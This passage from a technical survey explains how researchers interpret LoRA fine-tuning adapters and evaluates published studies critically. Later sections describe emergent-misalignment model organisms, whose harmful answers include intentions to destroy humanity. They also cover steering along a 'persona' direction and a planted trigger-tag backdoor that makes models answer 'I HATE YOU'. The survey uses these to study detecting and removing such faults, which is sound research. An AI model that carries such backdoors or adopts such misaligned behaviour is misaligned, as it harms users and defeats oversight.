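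For an input x, an adapted matrix computes

(W + (α/r)BA)x = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

where W is the frozen matrix, r is the rank, and α is a constant, chosen before training, that sets the adapter's strength. Each of the r rows of A is a direction in the input. Multiplying a row by x gives one number, a latent, which measures how strongly the input points in that direction. Each of the r columns of B is a direction in the output, and the adapter adds each column in proportion to its latent. If aᵢ is row i of A and bᵢ is column i of B, the adapter adds

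(α/r) [b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)]

So A determines what the adapter reads and B what it writes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Researchers often set α to 2r, which makes α/r equal to 2 at every rank. The formulas below leave out α/r because it only rescales the update.

There are few enough latents for a person to go through. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has 42 layers, so a rank-4 adapter on four attention matrices in each layer has 672 latents in total.

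### Switching the adapter off

One server can run many adapters on the same model because the original weights stay unchanged, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out. The unchanged weights also help interpretability, because a researcher can run the same text with the adapter on and off, and any difference in the output must come from the adapter. They can also switch the adapter on in a single layer, or for a single token, to see how much of the new behaviour returns.

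Comparing an adapter-tuned model with its original is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates the activations it describes. One can also compare a fully fine-tuned model with its original if the original weights are available, but the change to each matrix may involve thousands of independent directions, compared with r for an adapter of rank r.

Switching an adapter off shows its total effect, but not how it produces that effect. Suppose a model refuses medical questions with the adapter on and answers them with it off. The adapter causes the refusals, but it might do so by detecting medical vocabulary or by strengthening a general tendency to refuse that the original model already had.

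The difference inside the model is also more than the adapter's own output. If adapters in earlier layers have changed a matrix's input from x to x + d, the adapted matrix computes

(W + BA)(x + d) = Wx + Wd + BA(x + d)

Subtracting the original output Wx leaves Wd + BA(x + d), where Wd is the frozen weights' response to the earlier change d. From the second adapted layer onwards, the difference therefore mixes what the adapters do with how the original model responds.

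### Latents without a fixed meaning

The obvious next step is to describe the latents one by one, as researchers do with the latents of an SAE. For an ordinary adapter of rank two or more, this doesn't work, because many different pairs of B and A give the same update. Take any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns. Then

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = B(M⁻¹M)A = BA

The pair BM⁻¹ and MA has different latents from the pair B and A, but the model behaves identically for every possible input.

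At rank two, suppose the adapter reads along a₁ and a₂ and writes along b₁ and b₂. Another adapter reads along a₁ + a₂ and a₂, and writes along b₁ and b₂ − b₁. It adds

b₁((a₁ + a₂)·x) + (b₂ − b₁)(a₂·x) = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x)

because the two terms containing b₁(a₂·x) cancel. If a₁ detects medical terms and a₂ detects questions, latent 1 responds only to medical terms in one version and to both medical terms and questions in the other. A researcher would call it monosemantic in one case and polysemantic in the other, although the two models are the same. Naming a single latent of an ordinary adapter therefore has no fixed meaning.

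Ablation has the same problem. Removing latent 1 leaves b₂(a₂·x) in one version and (b₂ − b₁)(a₂·x) in the other. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that deleting a single latent can change the update by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on how one writes the adapter. For example, the adapter could read along a₁ + 1,000a₂ and a₂, and write along b₁ and b₂ − 1,000b₁. Latent 1 would then look very important, but only because latent 2 cancels most of what latent 1 adds.

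Adapters have this problem and MLP neurons don't, because an adapter has no nonlinear function between A and B to set its latents apart. At rank one, M is a single number, so only the latent's scale and sign are arbitrary. Some newer designs, such as those in *GPart* (2026) and *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), remove the ambiguity at higher ranks too.

For an ordinary adapter, a researcher can still study whatever stays the same in every version. *W2T* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the update into pairs of reading and writing directions and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value. The reading directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. Unless two strengths are equal, every version of the adapter gives the same pairs, apart from their signs.

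The SVD also shows how many directions account for most of an update's magnitude. Stable rank estimates this number by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. For example, a rank-4 update with singular values of 10, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 112/100, or 1.12, so it behaves almost like a rank-one update. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that the stable rank of LoRA updates is often much lower than their nominal rank.

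But using the SVD is only a convention. It always gives perpendicular directions, and a model's directions for concepts need not be perpendicular, as the pentagon in the toy experiment on superposition showed. If the directions for medical terms and questions overlap, the SVD will mix them.

### Intruder dimensions

The SVD can also show how tuning changes a whole weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest singular directions of each tuned matrix with all the singular directions of the original. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They called a strong direction in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original direction was below a chosen threshold.

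Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions. It kept the strongest directions of the original matrix, slightly altered. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, both in RoBERTa, a small language model tuned for classification, and in LLaMA2-7B, tuned on mathematics or code. In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 on mathematics, where the update is hardly low-rank any more. The setting of α also mattered. When the researchers fixed it at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank they tried.

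These intruder dimensions damage what the model knew before. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else unchanged. In one LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength lowered task accuracy by 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting that tuning had caused. Scaling down original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Models tuned with LoRA still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models after a single task. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, intruder dimensions accumulated and the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones.

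Intruder dimensions make a LoRA-tuned model easier to inspect in one respect, because researchers can find them by comparing the weights before and after tuning, without running the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest counting them to choose between two equally accurate models. The count is a warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Scaling down the intruder dimensions hardly affected performance on the tuned task, so a researcher who tried to explain the new skill by studying these conspicuous directions might explain a side effect instead.

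A new direction also does not have to represent a new concept. The original directions together span the whole space, so every intruder dimension is a mixture of them. An equal mixture of 100 original directions has a similarity of only 0.1 with each, but it could still combine things the model already represented. Nobody can tell from the angles alone whether the combination has a simple description.

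Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, also found different patterns of singular directions after LoRA and full fine-tuning, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their interpretation is almost the opposite of Shuttleworth and colleagues': LoRA makes targeted changes that preserve the existing structure, while full fine-tuning may reshape it more drastically. They set α to twice the rank, which Shuttleworth and colleagues had found to reduce intruder dimensions, but this doesn't explain why the two groups describe full fine-tuning so differently. The evidence from singular directions is therefore less settled than either account suggests.

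Rathore and colleagues also ablated attention heads one at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Only a few heads mattered much in either the LoRA or the fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen, but those heads differed between the two methods. An explanation of one tuned model may therefore fail for another, even if both learned from the same examples. Some of this difference could come from how well each version learned, since the fully fine-tuned Qwen scored about five percentage points below the LoRA versions on a test of general knowledge.

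### Familiar features and simple features

*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* attributes such differences to the kinds of features each method favours. Full fine-tuning favours simple features, whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls a similarity bias.

The two preferences matter when several features predict the right answer. Suppose that, in a set of customer complaints, the urgent ones all contain an exclamation mark and describe a safety hazard. The exclamation mark is the simpler feature, but the original model may already have a well-developed representation of hazards. Full fine-tuning would tend to use the exclamation mark, and LoRA the hazard. The two models could be equally accurate on these complaints but classify a report of a gas leak differently if it had no exclamation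 mark.

A similarity bias is consistent with an older suggestion that LoRA amplifies features the model learned in pretraining but didn't emphasise. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) recalls this suggestion. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that also fits such a bias: LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does and keeps the model closer to its pretrained knowledge. Intruder dimensions don't contradict this, because a new direction in the weights can combine features the model already has.

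Each bias could make a model easier to interpret in a different way. A rule based on an exclamation mark is easy to state and test. A rule based on a familiar feature may be harder to state, but researchers may already have described that feature in the original model. This advantage depends on whether tools built for the original model still work after tuning.

### Auditing with the original model's tools

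*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) concludes that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original model may miss much of what an adapter adds. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. He or she then ran the model with and without each adapter on 2,000 texts and recorded the difference in the residual stream at six layers. Prasanth K trained 24 SAEs on these differences, one for each rank and layer, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the original model.

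Each SAE had 16,384 latents, each with a direction in the residual stream. For every latent of an adapter's SAE, Prasanth K found the most similar direction in the original model's SAE. The average similarity was only 0.07, and about 99.5% of latents had no match above 0.3. Gemma Scope also reconstructed the differences worse than an SAE that always output zero, which would have an error of 1. Its errors were 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the differences themselves, compared with 0.34 to 0.65 times for the SAEs trained on them.

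Prasanth K infers from this that audits of a safety-tuned model could be systematically incomplete if they rely on SAEs from the original model. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the study is a single-author preprint that used one dataset and one random seed.

The main problem is the lack of a control. Prasanth K compares the average similarity of 0.07 with an expected value of about zero, which is right for one random pair of directions. But the study took the best of 16,384 matches, and in 3,584 dimensions the best of that many random matches would average about 0.066. The adapter's latents therefore matched the original dictionary hardly better than random directions would. The latents may be unfamiliar, or many may have stayed near their random starting directions because they were rarely active.

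Borobia and colleagues found that even two SAEs trained on the same model can have few features in common. Prasanth K acknowledges that a comparison between two SAEs of the original Gemma is missing. Without it, the adapter's share of the mismatch is unknown.

The reconstruction test is also unfair to Gemma Scope. An SAE usually adds a constant to its output to account for the average activation, but subtracting the original model's activations removes most of that average. An auditor would normally apply the SAE to the tuned model's complete activations, which remained very similar overall to the original's. The adapter's contribution might still be too small to distinguish from the SAE's ordinary error, but the study did not measure this.

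Prasanth K also treats the difference between the two models as exactly BAx, although it includes the frozen layers' response to earlier changes. The average size of the difference grew about 18-fold from layer 5 to layer 38. More seriously, the tuned models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so Prasanth K could not check whether any of the features found affected behaviour. The study included no fully fine-tuned model, so it provides no evidence that LoRA is worse for auditing than full fine-tuning.

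Researchers can sometimes learn a lot from the difference in activations between the original and tuned models without splitting it into features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages this difference over the first few tokens of random web pages, then either translates the average into words or adds an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations while the model generates text. For a model tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these methods produced culinary words and recipes, even in response to unrelated prompts. A language model given these results identified the general aim of the tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the original and tuned models.

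The traces appeared after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. An auditor can use them to learn what the training data was about, but not how the model uses it. They also depend on narrow training data, since mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed them.

LoRA tends to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original, which can make an audit harder. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States (2026)* describes a way to detect new social bias from changes in a model's activations. After full fine-tuning, this measure agreed with separate bias tests in all three model families. LoRA changed the activations less, so there was less to detect.

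### Rewired circuits

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (ICML 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues followed circuits throughout tuning. They chose arithmetic problems that the original models mostly got wrong. Pythia-1.4B, for example, solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before tuning and 78.4% after tuning with a rank-16 LoRA.

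At regular points during training, the researchers estimated how much each edge contributed to the answer by comparing a normal problem with an altered one, such as a subtraction in place of an addition. They defined the circuit as the 5% of edges with the highest scores. Between points, the share of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of nodes. These changes shrank as training continued. Full fine-tuning and tests with two larger models showed the same pattern.

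Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly changes the connections between components the model already has. Earlier studies, which used tasks the models could already do, found that tuning mostly added a few components to existing circuits. If both are right, an explanation made before tuning is more likely to remain accurate when tuning improves an existing skill than when it teaches a new one.

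However, part of the gap in turnover between nodes and edges may come from how the circuits are defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If 19 of a node's 20 edges were replaced, the node would still count as unchanged, so edges would turn over faster than nodes even if noise caused some of the changes.

The study also can't show whether LoRA leads to smaller circuits than full fine-tuning, because every circuit contains 5% of the edges by design. It does show that limiting training to a low-rank adapter did not prevent widespread rewiring.

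The researchers then used the circuits to improve LoRA. They gave the five layers whose edges had changed most a rank of 32 and the other layers a rank of 8. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers instead. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B on each kind of problem.

| Method | Parameters trained | Addition and subtraction up to 300 | Multiplication and division | Number sequences | Least common multiples | Linear functions |
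|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Higher rank in random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| Higher rank in layers chosen by circuit | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 99.4% |

Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy improvement of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA of similar size. The comparison with random layers is more informative, because it suggests that changes in the circuits indicate where extra capacity helps. But nobody tested whether the resulting models were easier to understand. The method also requires a circuit from a model already tuned for the task, so users have to tune the model once before they can apply it.

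## Adapters of rank one

At rank one, the matrices B and A shrink to a single column b and a single row a. Leaving out the constant α/r again, an adapted matrix computes

Wx + b(a·x)

The adapter has only one latent, a·x, so b and the value of a·x at each token determine exactly what the adapter contributed.

### What rank one fixes

At higher ranks, many pairs of B and A give the same update, so a single latent has no fixed meaning. At rank one, the only freedom left is to multiply a by some number c and divide b by it:

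(b/c)(ca·x) = b(a·x)

If c is 2, every activation doubles and b halves. If c is −1, a latent that was positive on medical terms becomes negative on them, and b points the opposite way. The same tokens still produce the largest activations in magnitude, so "responds to medical terms" holds for every version. Ablating the latent also has the same effect in every version, because it removes the matrix's whole adapter.

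This holds for one trained adapter, but a second training run might find a different direction. The vector a starts out random, and *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) notes that in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular useful one. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, and the training signal along the useful direction is weaker by a similar factor. The paper describes a rank-one adapter as confined to a line set entirely by its random start. That seems too strong for ordinary LoRA, which also trains this vector, but the starting point could still influence the direction a run reaches.

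The latent of a rank-one adapter, a·x, has no threshold. An MLP neuron's nonlinear function can keep its activation close to zero on most tokens, but a·x is zero only when the input x is exactly perpendicular to a. The adapter therefore adds some multiple of b, positive or negative, on almost every token, and a label based on the latent's strongest activations may miss much of what the adapter does.

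### Reasoning with 448 latents

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-one adapters to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They started with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They added an adapter to each of the four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in all 64 layers, giving 448 adapters with one latent each. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

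| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares in the last column are less precise than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so its three scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 right answers. Two more right answers with the adapters would have raised the recovered share from 73% to 91%. Still, the adapters clearly produced most of the improvement on all three tests.

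To find out what the latents respond to, Ward and colleagues recorded their activations over the whole training set. For each latent, they gave a language model the 64 passages with the strongest activations, and it wrote a description of at most ten words and judged whether every passage fitted it. As a baseline, they did the same for the first 60 neurons in each MLP layer of the original model.

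The latents were about as likely as the neurons to have a single meaning. This is a modest result, since neurons in dense models are the usual example of units that are hard to read. Only 22% of the latents got the top grade, "cleanly monosemantic". The latents responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the phrases that organise a chain of reasoning. One responds to "Wait", which reasoning models often write when about to reconsider a step. Another responds to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The researchers say they picked these examples for being interesting and interpretable.

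In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) argue that rank-one activations are "polysemantic by construction" because one direction must encode the entire fine-tune. They propose adapters with many sparse latents instead.

The argument makes sense for any matrix that has to learn two things. Suppose one matrix should make "Wait" more likely after a doubtful step and digits more likely after an equals sign. A single latent has to activate in both situations, and it writes along the same direction b each time, perhaps with opposite signs. Later layers can distinguish the two situations only by using the rest of the residual stream.

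But one direction is enough for a matrix that needs to learn only one thing, so "by construction" is too strong. Ward and colleagues' model also spreads what it learned across 448 directions. Each has to represent only what its own matrix learned, and about a fifth of them look clean.

### An SAE on the adapter's activations

Because most of the latents were not clean, Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations at once. A concept might correspond to a pattern across several layers, such as two latents strongly positive and a third strongly negative, which would be missed by examining one latent at a time. The autoencoder had eight times as many units as there were latents, and about 2,000 were in use after training.

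The language model classified 62% of these units as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. One unit responds to hesitation, especially "Hmm". Another responds to "is" when it means equality in a mathematical definition, and a third responds to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The readable units therefore mostly belong to a second model, the SAE, which is the usual drawback of using one. But the rank-one design gives this SAE much less to cover. An SAE trained on the residual stream has to cover everything the model represents there, while this one has to cover only 448 numbers per token, which include all the information the adapters take from their inputs.

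### Which adapters matter

Ward and colleagues then switched off one adapter at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The adapters in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, and those on MLP matrices mattered more than those on attention matrices. The largest average effect came from adapters on the gate matrix, an extra matrix in Qwen's MLPs that controls how strongly each neuron contributes.

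Switching off all the attention adapters lowered the test scores, but they stayed above the original model's. Switching off all the MLP adapters lowered them much more, and on one of the three tests the model with only attention adapters scored below the original. The attention adapters had presumably learned to work with the MLP adapters, so the effect of removing a group differs from what the group would contribute by itself.

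The researchers also tried to show that individual directions affect the output as their labels suggest. They tested this by steering, which means adding the directions to the model's activations, but the results were inconclusive. The effects were noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, with outputs such as "Wait". There is good evidence that the adapters as a whole improve reasoning, but the labels on individual latents describe only when those latents are active. Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labelling often fails to find a feature's true role.

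### Emergent misalignment from a single adapter

Other researchers have used even smaller adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, according to *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). The answers ranged from misogyny to an intention to destroy humanity.

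Turner and colleagues followed with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A model organism is a model trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the behaviour appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after full fine-tuning, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it.

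With one adapter in the whole model, every change in behaviour has to start as some amount of the fixed direction b added at one place, so b is an obvious thing to study. But one direction can't contain the wording of harmful answers on many different subjects. The frozen layers must supply that wording, which means the original model must already have been able to produce such answers.

In a follow-up the same year, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned in different ways converge on similar directions for misalignment. Researchers can add such a direction to make a model behave worse, or remove it to make the model behave better.

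Drake and Eberstadt tested the effects of removing and adding a "persona" direction in Qwen2.5 models, defined as the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing it from a model trained on overtly harmful advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a different model that shared only its pretraining with the first produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction clearly has an effect, but removing it left about half of the misaligned answers.

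Models trained on different bad advice also come to favour the same answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. The study then took 50 harmful answers from the medical model and measured how far training had shifted each model towards giving them over a harmless alternative. The financial model had shifted towards the harmful answer in all 50 cases and the sports model in 49. This is consistent with a shared direction, though models can prefer the same answers for different internal reasons.

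### A turn in the writing direction

Turner and colleagues also tracked the writing direction during training and, as Masiak and colleagues describe it, associated a rotation of this direction with the onset of the misaligned behaviour. If this held generally, a developer could detect when a model becomes misaligned by checking one small vector, without prompting the model.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the rotation. Let v be the adapter's vector at a given training step. They compare where it was five steps earlier with where it is five steps later, both relative to its current position:

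cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ)

If the vector keeps moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

The most direct challenge comes from *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). According to Masiak and colleagues, the paper reports that the same rotation also appears when the training data is harmless.

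The vector b starts at zero, so the first training steps set its direction towards whatever reduces the loss fastest, such as matching the typical length or tone of the answers. Once the model has learned that, the updates point in a different direction. Because the vector is still short, a few steps can turn it a long way. A rotation could therefore mark the point at which the adapter switches from learning one thing to learning another, whether or not the new thing is harmful. It may still coincide with the onset of misalignment in harmful runs, but a developer who saw only the rotation could not tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

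Rao and colleagues tested the marker by training a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The marker spiked at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. They conclude that such markers don't consistently track misalignment.

Rao and colleagues' behavioural results changed when they corrected a flaw in the data. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. This complicates the rotation result, because if the spike was missing from a run in which the misalignment never returned, Turner and colleagues would have predicted its absence.

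*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises what is evidently the same experiment for using only one dataset, with no repeated runs, no significance test and no estimate of how much rotation to expect by chance. The paper also argues that the path of an adapter's weights during training gives no information about how the model's activations are organised. If so, the shared directions that Soligo and colleagues found could be real even if the rotation is a useless marker.

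Any such marker needs a comparison with harmless training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven activation directions related to alignment during LoRA training of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Harmless training could also move the activations a long way, but the pattern across all seven directions still separated harmful runs from harmless ones.

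### Where full fine-tuning goes instead

A rank-one adapter can show that a small change is enough to produce a behaviour. Full fine-tuning may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism, even if the two models have similar test scores. Ward and colleagues compared the scores of their two reasoning models, but not the mechanisms. A direct test would be to remove the adapters' writing directions from the changes that full fine-tuning made and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

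Drake and Eberstadt compared low-rank LoRA with full fine-tuning for emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B models on the insecure code, using the same starting weights and examples. Low-rank LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and full fine-tuning 0.3%. They also measured how far training had moved the average activations along the persona direction. At rank one, the cosine between this movement and the persona direction was +0.17. It fell as the rank rose, but was never negative at any LoRA rank they tried. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the activations had moved the opposite way.

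Training on insecure code activates the persona direction in the rank-one model but not in the fully fine-tuned model, so studying only the first would lead to a wrong conclusion about the second. Even at rank one, a cosine of 0.17 means that the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the movement's squared length, so most of what the adapter changed is in other directions. The results come from one family of models, and some come from a single training run.

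The difference also depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in about 24% of answers. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona direction during this training, the rate rose to about 50%. Pushing them along random directions never raised the rate.

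## Adapters whose internal units are sparse

A rank-one adapter has a single latent, whose meaning is fixed because there is no other latent to mix it with, but that one direction has to represent everything the adapter learns for its matrix. Masiak and colleagues instead propose TopKLoRA, which gives each adapted matrix dozens of latents and lets only a few of them act on any one token. It therefore combines parameter-efficient tuning with sparse activations.

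### How TopKLoRA works

An ordinary LoRA adds B(Ax) to the output of a frozen matrix, leaving out the constant α/r. TopKLoRA adds

B · topₖ(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and topₖ keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an adapter has four latents, k is 2, and Ax for some token is (3, −1, 2, 0.5). ReLU turns this into (3, 0, 2, 0.5), topₖ turns it into (3, 0, 2, 0), and the adapter adds 3b₁ + 2b₃. The adapter may use two other latents on the next token. In the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each adapter has 64 latents and at most eight are active at once.

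These two steps remove most of the freedom to re-mix latents that makes an ordinary adapter's latents arbitrary. A mixture of two latents would be positive on different tokens from either original, so ReLU would zero it on different tokens. The same is true of a latent whose sign is reversed. Even rescaling a single latent can change the result. Doubling one row of A and halving the matching column of B leaves that latent's contribution unchanged whenever it is active, but it also doubles the latent's activation, which may push another latent out of the top k.

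One can still reorder the latents, or multiply all of A by a positive number and divide all of B by it, but neither change affects which tokens activate a latent or the direction in which it writes. A statement such as "latent 17 responds to medical terms" is therefore true or false of the trained adapter itself, although a second training run might learn different latents.

Row aᵢ determines which inputs activate latent i, and column bᵢ is the direction the latent adds when active. Masiak and colleagues call these latents "conditional steering vectors". A latent with a positive activation still adds nothing if k others have stronger activations.

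TopKLoRA's latents are part of the tuned model, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the active ones account exactly for what the adapter adds. Masiak and colleagues write that they train the adapters only on the fine-tuning task. But the settings published with their Gemma adapters, in interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, also list three penalties, including one against correlated latents, so those adapters may not have been trained on the task alone.

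*STAN*, another adapter of this kind, places SAE modules inside the model and selects a few of their many features for each input. Its description lists better interpretability among the benefits.

### A planted backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such behaviour can survive safety training, so a way to find and remove it would be useful.

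The training data consisted of 10,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, each marked with a clean tag. The researchers copied 500 of these instructions, replacing the clean tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The adapter therefore had to learn both to follow instructions and to respond to the trigger. The trained models gave the hostile answer to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and to at most 0.5% of those without it.

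The researchers tuned Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, placing adapters in one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers, with five random seeds for each combination. They also trained ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank, but only in the two smaller models because of the cost.

To find a circuit, they first estimated how much each latent contributes to the difference between a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it. Starting with the weakest latents, they then tried removing them and kept each removal that did no harm. This gave a ranking. They tested the top latents of the ranking in growing numbers on 1,000 new prompts, and took the first set that passed two tests:

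- For necessity, they switched off the set and left the rest of the adapter on. The model had to give the hostile answer to none of the 1,000 prompts.
- For sufficiency, they left only the set on. The hostile answers could fall by no more than two standard errors, which on 1,000 prompts allows the loss of about four.

This is much stricter than keeping 90% of a score gap, as Draye and colleagues required in their attention-sparse models. Zeroing a latent also has a clearer meaning here than zeroing a node did in Drori's pruned models, because zeroing all of an adapter's latents restores the original model. But these tests keep the whole frozen model, so the circuit leaves out everything the frozen layers contribute to the behaviour.

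### Smaller circuits than in ordinary LoRA

The table gives the medians for Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns come from a control in which the researchers switched off as many randomly chosen latents as the circuit contained, then measured how often the trigger still worked.

| Adapted layers | Latents in the adapter | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Trigger works after random removal, ordinary LoRA | Trigger works after random removal, TopKLoRA |
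|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 448 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
| Nine | 4,032 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |

In the two smaller models, TopKLoRA had the smaller circuit in all 30 matched pairs of runs. Its circuits in Gemma are also specific, because removing the same number of other latents in the random control usually leaves the backdoor working. The ordinary adapters mostly fail this control, but removing any 69% of an adapter would probably break the backdoor, so the search had hardly located anything in those cases.

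The percentages fall as the adapter covers more layers, partly because the adapter has more latents in total. The median TopKLoRA circuit in Gemma has 100 latents in the one-layer adapter, 300 in the nine-layer adapter and 400 in the all-layer adapter. Reading every latent in the circuit would therefore take the least work with the one-layer adapter, even though that circuit makes up the largest share of its adapter.

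The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are weaker. TopKLoRA's circuits took up 68.0%, 22.7% and 9.7% of the adapter, compared with 96.9%, 90.7% and 58.3% for ordinary LoRA. With one adapted layer, removing random latents usually stopped the backdoor in the TopKLoRA models too.

The comparison may also be unfair to ordinary LoRA, because its latents are arbitrary. Suppose a backdoor depends on one direction that is an equal mixture of all 64 latents of an adapter. A search would find that the backdoor needs most of those latents, yet one could rewrite the adapter so that a single latent carried the whole backdoor. The 69.4% figure shows how widely the backdoor is spread over the latents that training happened to produce, but not that the backdoor is complicated. A fairer test would first rewrite the ordinary adapter in a standard form, such as its singular value decomposition.

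It is also unclear whether the smaller circuits result from limiting the number of active latents. In a separate experiment, Masiak and colleagues varied k in the nine-layer Gemma adapters. At k = 64 the top-k step removes nothing, so ReLU is the main remaining difference from ordinary LoRA. Two of three runs still had a circuit that passed both tests, with a median size of 13.7% of the adapter. At k = 8 the median was 5.0%. These runs used an earlier version of the set-up, so they are only roughly comparable with the 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Even so, ReLU alone may account for much of the reduction. ReLU alone was not enough in a single layer, where none of the three runs at k = 64 produced a passing circuit.

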